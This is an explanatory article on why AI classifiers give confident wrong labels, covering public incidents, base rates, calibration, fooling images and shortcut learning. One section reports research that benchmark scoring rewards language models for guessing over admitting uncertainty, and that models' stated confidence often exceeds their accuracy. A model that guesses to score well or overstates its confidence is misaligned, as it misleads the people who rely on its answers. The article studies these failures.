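# Why AI classifiers make confident errors when they lack context: well-known cases in vision, text and recommendation

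## How classifiers label things, and what context they lack

A classifier is a computer system that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of labels, usually with a score for how well the label fits. Classifiers filter junk email, detect traffic lights in camera images, identify banned posts on social networks and compare shoppers' faces with lists of suspects. Some of their mistakes look absurd to people. In July 2021 a Tesla owner posted a video of a car mistaking the moon for a yellow traffic light, which is recorded in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, as *Tesla's Autopilot Misidentified the Moon as Yellow Stop Light*. In October 2025 a gun-detection system at a Maryland high school flagged a teenager who had a packet of crisps, and police handcuffed him, as The Baltimore Banner reported in *Baltimore County school gun detection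 system mistook a bag of chips*. In 2018 Facebook removed a passage of the Declaration of Independence, posted by a Texas newspaper, as hate speech. In *Coming face to face with Rite Aid's allegedly unfair use* (2023), the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that face-matching software had led staff at the drugstore chain Rite Aid to treat innocent shoppers as thieves.

A person judging the same cases would also take into account that traffic lights do not hang in the night sky, that the boy had just been eating his crisps, and that the newspaper's text dates from 1776. Context is any such information that a competent person would use to judge a case but the classifier does not use. A confident error is a wrong label with a high score, or a wrong label that people or machines act on as if it were certain.

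### From input to action

A spam filter is about the simplest case. It takes one email as input and computes its features, which are measurable properties such as the number of links, the age of the sender's address or the frequency of the word "invoice". Engineers used to choose features by hand. Most current image and text classifiers are neural networks, which learn features during training, and even the developers often struggle to describe these features in words.

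From the features the classifier computes a score for each label. In the simplest design it multiplies each feature value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

Training sets the weights and the constant $b$. A higher total $z$ gives the label a higher score. Developers usually rescale the scores so that they add up to 1 across all the labels, say 0.94 for "spam" and 0.06 for "not spam", and a product may then display "94%". That number matches the chance that the label is right only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that about 94% of the labels it scores at 0.94 are correct.

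A classifier's features can leave out most of what a reader would want to know. In 2023, GPTZero, a detector of AI-written text, relied on two properties of a text, perplexity and burstiness, neither of which includes its author or date. Ars Technica's *Why AI detectors think the US Constitution was written by AI* (2023) explains that perplexity measures how far the wording departs from what a language model would predict, and burstiness measures how much the sentences vary in length and structure. Low values of either made GPTZero more likely to label the text as AI-written.

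The system then acts if the score is above a threshold, which the vendor or the operator chooses. If the owner of the spam filter raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95, the classifier stays the same, but fewer good emails land in the junk folder and more spam reaches the inbox.

The last step is the action, which may be automatic or involve several people. In Baltimore County, Omnilert's software searches frames from school cameras for guns. The Baltimore Banner reports that, for the crisp-packet alert, Omnilert's monitoring team looked at an image and forwarded it to school safety staff with a short video and the camera's location. Those staff then validate or cancel an alert, and according to the Banner, they notify the police only when they validate it. Reviewers can add context that the classifier never had, but that context can be lost if the person who finally acts has only the first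 image.

### Three ways context goes missing

Sometimes the context a classifier needs was never recorded. For example, a doorbell camera might film a man climbing through a window of his own home because he has locked himself out, and a classifier might label the clip "break-in". The clip doesn't show that he lives there, so even a better model couldn't extract that fact from it. The information has to come from another source, such as a neighbour who recognises him.

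Sometimes the information exists but never reaches the classifier. Suppose a customer phones her bank to say she will be in Lisbon for a week, and the clerk records this in the call centre's files. The fraud classifier receives only the amount, shop and place of each payment, so it blocks her card on the first evening. The remedy is mostly a matter of connecting the databases, although a company may have good reasons, such as privacy, to keep them separate.

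Context errors are hardest to spot when the context was in the input but had little or no effect on the score. For example, a bank might email its customers a warning that quotes a typical scam message in full and adds "never reply to anything like this". The spam filter receives the whole email, but its weights respond strongly to the scam phrases and hardly at all to the warning around them, so the email goes to junk. The filter needs different training, or a model that can represent how a quotation relates to the text around it, rather than more data about this email.

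It can be difficult to tell from outside whether a classifier never received the relevant context or received it and didn't use it. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) cites a woman in China who was publicly shamed for jaywalking because her picture was on the side of a bus. The camera would normally have captured some of the bus along with her face. The software may have cropped the image to her face before the matching step, or it may have passed on the whole frame without the bus affecting the result. Operators rarely publish this kind of detail, so explanations of why a classifier failed are often inferences, even when the failure itself is certain.

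Two common reasons for such failures are proxy features and distribution shift. A proxy feature is one that correlates with the right label in the training data but is not what the label means. Distribution shift is a difference between a system's training data and the data it processes in use.

### False alarms when the real thing is rare

A yes/no decision has four possible outcomes. The system can flag something real (a true positive), flag something harmless (a false positive), miss something real (a false negative) or leave something harmless unflagged (a true negative). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the system flags. It is easily confused with precision, which is the share of flagged cases that are real.

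$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN} \qquad\qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

A student who walks past a camera every day cares about the false-positive rate, while a police officer who has just received an alert needs to know the precision. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the target is among all the cases the system examines.

Suppose a system examines 10,000 items, 10 of which are harmful. It flags 99% of the harmful items and 1% of the harmless ones.

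| | Real (10 items) | Harmless (9,990 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | about 10 | about 100 |
| Not flagged | about 0 | about 9,890 |

About 110 alarms go off and about 10 of them are right, a precision of roughly 9%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

$$P(\text{real}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{real})\,P(\text{real})}{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{real})\,P(\text{real}) + P(\text{flag}\mid\text{harmless})\,P(\text{harmless})}$$

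$$= \frac{0.99 \times 0.001}{0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.09$$

A vendor could truthfully advertise this system as 99% accurate, since it handles about 9,900 of the 10,000 items correctly, even though ten out of eleven alarms would be false. Its precision would rise to 50% if 100 of the 10,000 items were real, and to about 92% if 1,000 were. To reach 90% precision at the original base rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 9,000.

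Real base rates can be lower still. Baltimore's city schools use Evolv scanners at the entrances of 27 high schools. *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*, from CBS News, reports that school leaders told a city committee the scanners handle 14,000 entries each morning and roughly 30% trigger an alert, nearly always for something like a laptop or a drink can. That is about 4,200 alerts a day. The scanners found no weapon in the previous school year, so their precision for that year was zero. If no pupil brought a weapon, a scanner with a tiny false-positive rate would also have had a precision of zero, but staff would have had far fewer bags to search.

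News reports often blur these quantities. Maryland's Inspector General for Education examined the thousands of Omnilert alerts in Baltimore County's schools, and The Baltimore Banner reported that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reported that 99% of the alerts were false positives. That is a stronger claim, because a toy gun or a police officer's holstered pistol might set off an alert that needs no call to the police but is not plainly a mistake about the object. Neither figure is a false-positive rate, which would require a count of all the harmless scenes that the software did not flag.

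### How errors come to light

Outsiders seldom see a company's own log of its classifier's mistakes. They learn of errors because a user posts a video or screenshot, a journalist follows it up, a regulator publishes a file, or a lawyer brings a complaint to court. The AI Incident Database collects this material. McGregor modelled it on the shared accident records of commercial aviation, so that product managers and engineers could look up what had gone wrong with similar systems. It began with more than 1,000 reports from the popular, trade and academic press, grouped by incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it held 1,460 incidents by 2026. The editors define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system plays some part, so an entry shows only that somebody reported a harm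 or near harm.

The collection depends on what a fairly small group of people happen to read. Of 5,866 submissions, Mengesha and colleagues count 4,932 from 123 named contributors, most of whom send in articles they come across. For an error to enter the database, somebody must first notice the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it. The report must then be picked up for the database and found to fit its definition. If half of the remaining cases survived each of these six steps (an invented figure), fewer than 2% would reach the database.

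The cases that become well known are not a random sample. Mengesha and colleagues expect the best coverage for sudden, novel, English-language cases with an articulate victim and an obvious link to AI. Their example of a case that would be missed is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. The lender eventually replaces the model, and nobody ever identifies the pattern. The driver of a car that misclassifies the moon can film the error and share it as a joke. The loan applicant is also misclassified, but gets only a refusal, with no sign that anything went wrong.

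The public record overrepresents odd errors compared with dull ones. McGregor expected something like this from the start, observing that the incidents with the most reports are typically more damaging, more sensational, or both. According to the AI Incident Database itself, readers' interests can affect which incidents the press covers. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) also lists among its limitations that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI firms. A long list of Tesla or Facebook errors is therefore weak evidence that their classifiers are worse than a smaller company's.

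The record also can't be used to calculate error rates. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, cites the database for a 50% year-over-year rise in reported incidents from 2022 to 2024. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, explains that such a rise is hard to interpret because more failures, better detection, more diligent reporting and wider use of AI would each produce it. A rate needs a denominator, the number of occasions on which the error could have happened. The denominator is every harmless input for a false-positive rate and every alert for precision, and a collection of notable false alarms contains neither. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI inflates the count, while routine failures lower it as they gradually stop being news. It suggests that underreporting probably outweighs the inflation by a wide margin.

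Entries in the database don't all count the same thing. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances, because a few described a general pattern and others described a single person.

Self-driving cars are the main exception. US regulators require certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes, and companies publish mileage, so an analyst can calculate crashes per mile. Mengesha and colleagues take 537 matching crash reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025 from the federal data. The fleets also drove many more miles in the second year, so the near-doubling does not by itself mean that the cars became more dangerous. For other systems, the databases show only that a type of error can happen and roughly the minimum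 number of times it has.

### What each kind of source can support

For questions about how often something happens, Mengesha and colleagues rank direct measurement from an authoritative source first, then estimates pieced together from partial sources, then expert judgement. They recommend giving no estimate when even experts cannot agree on a plausible range, or when the range spans more than a factor of a hundred. A single case needs a different ranking because the question is what happened and why.

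An official investigation with access to the operator's records is usually the best source on how a classifier labelled something and what context it lacked. The Baltimore Banner reports that the inspector general in Maryland attributed the crisp-packet alert to the position and movement of the student's hand, whereas most headlines had blamed the packet. A regulator's complaint can also draw on internal documents, as when the FTC counted Rite Aid's alerts store by store, but its claims remain allegations unless a court upholds them or the company admits them. A private lawsuit calls for even more caution because one side chooses which facts to present. The students' complaint over the crisp-packet alert puts the system's confidence at 90%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, and no court has yet ruled on it.

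Operators know the most about their own systems but also have the strongest reasons to present them well, so their statements are most credible when they embarrass the operator. For example, Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) published a timeline in which its own staff cancelled the alert about 17 minutes before the first police officer arrived. The district had no motive to invent that detail. A company's assurance that its system worked as intended is much less credible, because "as intended" can describe almost any outcome that includes a human review.

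A user's video is good evidence that a display showed a certain label at a certain moment, but it is poor evidence of the cause and doesn't show how often the error happens. News articles are only as reliable as their sources, and several articles may rely on one witness. The moon entry in the AI Incident Database lists three reports: the owner's post, a Business Insider article about that post, and a CNN article about the network's own test drive in a Tesla. The only evidence about the moon is therefore one driver's video, and the entry accordingly says that the car "allegedly" kept slowing down. The database generally has little technical detail, and *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) criticizes existing repositories for lacking robust mechanisms for technical input. The moon entry doesn't give the score that the car's software assigned to the yellow-light label,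 or show whether map data about the junctions ahead reached the classifier.

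## How a wrong answer gets a high score

The last step in most neural-network classifiers is a formula called softmax, which turns the raw totals for the labels into percentages. For $K$ labels with raw outputs $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the score of label $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Suppose an animal classifier has the labels "dog", "cat" and "horse", and its raw outputs for a photograph are 8, 3 and 1. The exponentials of these outputs are about 2,981, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to about 3,004. "Dog" scores 2,981/3,004, or 99.2%, while "cat" gets 0.7% and "horse" 0.1%. The raw output for "dog" is less than three times that for "cat", but the exponential makes its score almost 150 times as large.

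### A label for everything

A classifier with three labels gives each one a percentage, and the percentages add up to 100 whatever the photograph shows. If the photograph shows a goat and none of the labels is "goat", the classifier can't return "none of these", and it may well give "dog" a score of 99%.

Softmax also uses only the gaps between the raw outputs, not their overall level. Outputs of −2, −7 and −9 give the same percentages as 8, 3 and 1, because each is 10 lower. The lower set might mean that the photograph has few features of any of the three animals, but a user who sees only "dog, 99%" can't tell the two cases apart.

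Object detectors, which draw boxes around things in an image and label them, often give each label a separate yes/no score instead of using softmax. *YOLOv3* (2018), which describes a popular detector, does this because "woman" and "person" can both be right for the same box. The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, computes each score from a single raw output, $z$, so the scores needn't add up to 100%. Outputs of 8, 3 and 1 would give 99.97%, 95% and 73%. Outputs of −2, −7 and −9 would give 12% and two scores below 0.1%, so no label would pass a threshold of 50%.

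The detector also computes an "objectness" score for whether a box contains any object. *YolOOD* (2022) explains that the software discards boxes with low objectness, then those with low label scores, and thins out the rest by non-maximum suppression. A detector can therefore leave the goat unlabeled, but it can also call the goat a dog with a score of 95% if the goat has enough of the features that went with dogs in training.

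### Measuring calibration

Only a comparison with actual results can show whether a classifier is well calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\text{label is right} \mid \text{score} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

No test set has enough answers with a score of exactly 0.8137 to check this directly. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins of similar scores and compare the average score in each bin with the share of right answers. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps and gives more weight to fuller bins:

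$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{average score}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total. Say a classifier gives 60 answers with scores around 95%, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 40 answers with scores around 65%, of which 26 (65%) are right. The gap between score and accuracy is 15 points in the first bin and 0 in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points.

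A classifier with a low ECE can still make confident errors, and its scores may not show which answers are wrong. For example, a classifier that is right 70% of the time could reach an ECE of zero by giving every answer a score of 70%. Even with perfect calibration, one in every hundred answers with a score of 99% is wrong, so a system that gives a million such answers a day would make 10,000 confident errors a day.

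Guo and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of neural networks on six image datasets and three collections of text, and found that it was typically between 4% and 10%. The highest figure, 16.5%, came from a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. LeNet, an older design with five layers, had an ECE of 4.9% on the same photographs, although it got more of the labels wrong.

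The team then varied the design of the networks. Deeper and wider networks had a higher ECE, and so did networks trained with less weight decay, a technique that penalises large weights. Guo and colleagues suggest a plausible cause, though they don't claim to have proved it. Training minimises a loss, which for each example is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the score of the right label. The loss is 0.105 at a score of 90% and 0.010 at 99%. Once a large network labels nearly all its training images correctly, the main way left to reduce the loss is to raise the scores. The scores then also rise on new images, where the network makes more mistakes. In one training run, the loss on new images rose while the share of wrong labels on those images fell from 29% to 27%.

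Temperature scaling was the best remedy they tested and one of the simplest. It divides every raw output by the same number $T$ before softmax. Developers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on examples held back from training. With $T = 2$, the outputs 8, 3 and 1 become 4, 1.5 and 0.5, and the score for "dog" falls from 99.2% to 89.9%. The label stays the same because dividing by a positive number doesn't change which output is largest. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

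Calibrating a classifier on examples held back from training makes its percentages more useful on average but doesn't correct wrong labels. A goat mislabelled as a dog is still labelled "dog", with an adjusted confidence of, say, 90%. The method also assumes that the held-back examples resemble the data the classifier will process in use, and calibration often gets worse when the data change.

### Are newer image classifiers still overconfident?

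Guo and colleagues found that the modern networks of 2017 were overconfident, and people still often repeat this as a general fact about neural networks. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Some of the newest, including Vision Transformers, were more accurate and better calibrated than the networks in the 2017 study. In one family of models, 300 times as much pretraining data barely changed the expected calibration error (ECE) after temperature scaling, so the team suspected that the architecture mattered more.

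Some later models are underconfident instead. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested ConvNeXt, which labelled 86.2% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 categories. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 9.4%, mostly because its confidence scores were too low. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6%. The rankings did not hold on four sets of medical images, where convolutional networks (the older type of design) were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation.

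A classifier's age and accuracy are therefore poor guides to whether its 90% is too high or too low. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that filtering a detector's boxes after the network has run can also change the calibration considerably. Without a calibration test of Omnilert's software on school camera footage, nobody can read the 90% reported for the crisp packet as a nine-in-ten chance of a gun.

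### High scores for unfamiliar inputs

Standard calibration tests use images that belong to one of the labels. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) instead searched for images that didn't fit any label. They started with random images, made random changes, and kept any version that got a higher score for some label. They did this with LeNet, trained on handwritten digits, and AlexNet, trained on ImageNet.

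For each of the ten digits LeNet recognizes, the procedure took at most 50 rounds to produce images that looked like television static but scored at least 99.99% as that digit. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds the median score was about 22%, although images for 45 of the 1,000 categories reached 99%. When the procedure generated regular patterns instead, the median rose to 88%. Many of these patterns contained part of the real object, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball". The stitching was enough to distinguish baseballs from the other 999 categories, so an image could score high without the rest of the ball.

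Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because a classifier learns boundaries between labels. The region on the "baseball" side of a boundary can be far larger than the part that contains photographs of baseballs. An image deep inside that region gets a high score even if it is nothing like the training examples.

One possible fix is to add a label for fooling images and retrain. This helped a lot for ImageNet, where the median score of newly generated patterns dropped from 88% to 12%. It didn't help for the digits, even after 15 rounds. These images came from a deliberate search, so the experiment shows that classifiers can give high scores to meaningless images, but not how often an ordinary camera would produce such images. AlexNet also dates from 2012, so its exact figures are weak evidence about current models.

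*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a more general result for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged.

1. A ReLU unit has a graph made of two straight pieces. A network of such units therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every raw output is a straight-line (affine) function of the input.
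2. Take almost any input $x$ and multiply it by a larger and larger number $\alpha$. This moves it outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave a region and come back to it later. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there for good.
3. In this last region, each raw output changes at a constant rate as $\alpha$ grows. Unless two labels tie for the highest rate, one label pulls ahead of all the others, and its lead grows without limit.
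4. Softmax depends only on the gaps between raw outputs, so the score of the leading label approaches 100%.

With two labels, softmax gives the top label a probability of 99.3% if its logit is 5 higher than the other's, and 99.995% if it is 10 higher. Temperature scaling divides this gap by a constant $T$, which can't prevent the probability from approaching 100% if the gap grows without limit.

The paper acknowledges that its theorem is limited because pixels have a minimum and a maximum brightness, so a real image can't move outward forever. Hein and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers. Its top score averaged 80% on these, compared with 95% on new images from its own ten categories. The scores helped distinguish the two kinds of image, but not reliably.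 A threshold that let through 95% of the familiar images would also have let through 78% of the house numbers.

They also trained the network to give roughly equal scores to all labels on random noise, including noise they had altered to provoke high scores. This reduced the average top score on house numbers to 26%, but on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like those in CIFAR-10, the average stayed at 76%. The method worked best on inputs obviously unlike the training images, and a goat among dogs is closer to the CIFAR-100 case.

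Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that generative models, which estimate how likely an input is, would assign fooling images a low probability. In 2018 Hein and colleagues cited studies in which such models assigned high probabilities to unfamiliar images. Their own theorem doesn't cover transformers, because attention layers multiply quantities computed from the input and so aren't made of straight pieces. The proof therefore doesn't apply to many current systems, but those systems may still give high scores to unfamiliar inputs.

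### Language models and the reward for guessing

Developers can also use a language model as a classifier by asking it which label fits a post or a photograph. The model applies softmax at every step to choose the next token (a word or part of a word), but users usually see only the text. "Her birthday is 7 March" reads the same whether the model gave the date a probability of 95% or 2%.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They trace such errors to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to predict a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has barely encountered. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they predict that the model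 will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in the text is true.

A model at this stage can be well calibrated and still produce falsehoods. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterwards.

The second stage is meant to turn the model into a useful assistant, and here Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers try to do well on. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, so guessing scores better on average than admitting uncertainty. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but could still rank "I don't know"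 below an answer with made-up facts.

Their proposal is to state a confidence target $t$ in each question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

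The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much of the overconfidence in current models comes from these tests, since the paper doesn't train one model under each marking scheme and compare them. The paper also notes that the second stage reduces some errors, such as repeating conspiracy theories.

### Stated confidence against actual accuracy

When a user asks a language model how sure it is, the percentage it gives is generated text and may not match its internal probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 commercial models and asked for a percentage with each answer. Because expected calibration error depends on the choice of bins, the paper relied mainly on the Brier score, the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong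 answer adds 0.90 to the sum if the model stated 95%, compared with 0.09 if it stated 30%.

Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence each time would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, and nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. The Brier score also improves with accuracy, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

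*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. In an extreme case, described in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled only about 10% of them. The selection probably widened the gap, because a model that picks problems by its own estimates will tend to pick those where the estimates are too high.

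Models that take images as well as text have similar problems. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found most of them systematically overconfident, though OpenAI's o3 was well calibrated on all the tasks tested. *VL-Calibration* (2026) reports that its training method cut the expected calibration error of Qwen3-VL models from 42% to 10%. However, *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) examined models trained in this way and found that the training had not tied their stated confidence more closely to what they had extracted from the image or to their reasoning about it. The link to the image was the weakest. A model's stated confidence of 80% may therefore match its accuracy over a thousand photographs but barely change when it misreads one of them.

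## Proxy features: right answers for the wrong reasons

A classifier can label nearly every test image correctly without having learned what the label means. Training favours any feature that correlates with the right label, including proxy features. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls a rule based on such a proxy a "shortcut". A shortcut does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions, such as everyday use. One of the paper's examples is a network that seems to recognise cows well but fails when the cow isn't on grass.

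### Grass as a stand-in for cows

Suppose that half the pictures in a training set show cows and half show other animals. The background (grass or no grass) predicts the right label in 95% of the pictures, and a crude shape cue, such as a boxy body on four legs, does so in 90%. A classifier that can use only one of these cues will make 50 errors per 1,000 pictures with the background and 100 with the shape, so it will learn to use the background.

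| Cue used | Training pictures | New pictures from the same collection | Pictures where the background tells nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 95% right | 95% right | 50% right |
| Shape | 90% right | 90% right | 90% right |

Developers usually set aside a random part of their collection for testing. Cows appear with grass in that part too, so the background rule scores five points higher than the shape rule on the test.

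A classifier that can use both cues gives exactly the same labels. Assume that the cues err independently of each other. When both point to "cow", Bayes' rule gives a probability of

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.90}{0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.10} \approx 99.4\%$$

When the shape and the background disagree, the classifier follows the background, which is the more reliable of the two, and gives its label a probability of about 68%. The shape affects only the score. These scores are perfectly calibrated on the original collection. On pictures where the background is uninformative, the two cues agree half the time, and the labels are then scored at 99.4% but are right only 90% of the time. When the cues disagree, the labels are scored at 68% but are right only 10% of the time.

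The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes proxies that exist in the world from those that arise from the way people collect data. Waterbirds spend more time on water than other birds do, so even a representative set of photographs would link them to water. If a photographer's signature appears on all the waterbird pictures and on none of the others, that link exists only in the dataset, and more careful collection would remove it. Geirhos and colleagues argue that making a dataset much larger doesn't by itself remove shortcuts.

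"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" also shows why ordinary test results can't reveal a shortcut. It describes a small network trained to distinguish stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons always in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, location or, because the moons were smaller, the number of white pixels. Nothing in the training pictures marked shape as the intended rule, and all three rules would have passed a test on similar pictures. When location no longer predicted the answer, the network did no better than chance.

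### Why networks rely on easy features

In the cow example, the classifier relies on the background because it is the more accurate cue. Neural networks can also rely on a less accurate cue if it is easier to extract. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input).

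In one study, researchers generated artificial data with two features. The "core" feature indicated the right label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how strong the "shortcut" feature was and how often it indicated the right label. Because some use of a correlated feature is sensible, they compared each neural network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the stronger one. When the shortcut was 64 times as strong as the core feature, they relied on it too much even though it was right only 85% of the time. This bias was larger in deeper networks.

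The team found a similar effect in images of a coloured circle and a coloured square. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too heavily on the colour of the larger object, even when the smaller one was a better guide to the label. Hermann and colleagues suggest that networks may rely on backgrounds because the background usually covers more of a photograph than the animal does.

A model may use a proxy even when another feature gives the right label every time. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a linear model received 300 numbers for each of 1,000 training examples. One number, either $+1$ or $-1$, always matched the label. Another, either $+10$ or $-10$, matched the label's sign in 90% of cases. The other 298 were random noise. The model learned to label every training example correctly, but it was right less than 40% of the time on new examples, where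 the large number matched the label's sign only 10% of the time.

The explanation lies in the loss, which for each example is

$$\ln(1 + e^{-m})$$

where the margin $m$ is positive if the label is right and grows as the model's raw output moves further towards the right label. To reach a margin of 1, the model needs a weight of 1 on the perfect feature but only 0.1 on the large one. For data like these, training tends towards the smallest weights that give every example at least a fixed margin, so the large feature is the cheaper choice. It gives the wrong answer for about 100 of the 1,000 examples. The model fits those by memorising their random noise, which is no help with new examples.

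Hermann and colleagues, by contrast, found little bias in linear models. Their data had no separate noise for a model to memorise, which probably explains at least part of the difference. A strong proxy therefore does not always mislead a simple model.

A proxy can also be harmless if it is hard to learn. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, stacked pairs of small pictures like the halves of a domino. The network had to classify the bottom picture as a coat or a dress. The top picture was a proxy that matched the label perfectly in training. When the top pictures were of aeroplanes and cars, which are harder to tell apart than coats and dresses, the network still got 99% right after the researchers blanked them out. When the top pictures were handwritten zeros and ones, which are easier, it got only 51% right without them. Accuracy on complete dominoes was above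 99% in both cases, so it didn't reveal when the network was relying on the proxy.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a small network can learn the proxy first and then fail to learn the real rule. In the paper's data, the label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input predicts it alone. A third input, the proxy, usually matches the label. The network's reliance on the proxy grows exponentially at first. Once the network labels most examples correctly by a wide margin, little loss is left to drive further learning, and the real rule remains suppressed.

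The full proof covers only two-layer networks and an extreme case, in which the share of examples that contradict the proxy shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when this share is fixed, the network eventually learns the real rule but also retains the proxy.

### Huskies, camera traps and swapped backgrounds

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes the best-known demonstration of a proxy, in which researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They used 20 training photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

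The researchers wanted to find out whether people would notice that the classifier was relying on snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its answers, eight of them right, and 10 of the students said they trusted it. The students then saw which parts of each picture had influenced the answer. After that, only three trusted the classifier, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The experiment is good evidence that such explanations can help people spot a proxy, although the sample was small. It doesn't show that classifiers tend to confuse huskies with wolves, because the researchers set this one up to do so.

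The same paper has a less famous example in which nobody planted the proxy. A classifier of online posts about Christianity and atheism got 94% of its test posts right, but only 57% of a new collection of web pages on the same subjects. The posts contained headers and authors' names that gave away the label. After the researchers removed many of these features and retrained the classifier, its accuracy rose to 69% on the web pages but fell to 89% on the test posts, so choosing by test accuracy alone would have favored the original classifier.

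In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a network to identify animals in pictures from camera traps at ten sites in the American Southwest. A camera trap stays in one place and takes a picture when something warm or moving passes, so the background hardly changes from one picture to the next. The researchers tested the network on pictures from other days at those sites and from nine new sites with broadly the same mix of species. It mislabelled 19% of the animals at the familiar sites and 41% at the new ones.

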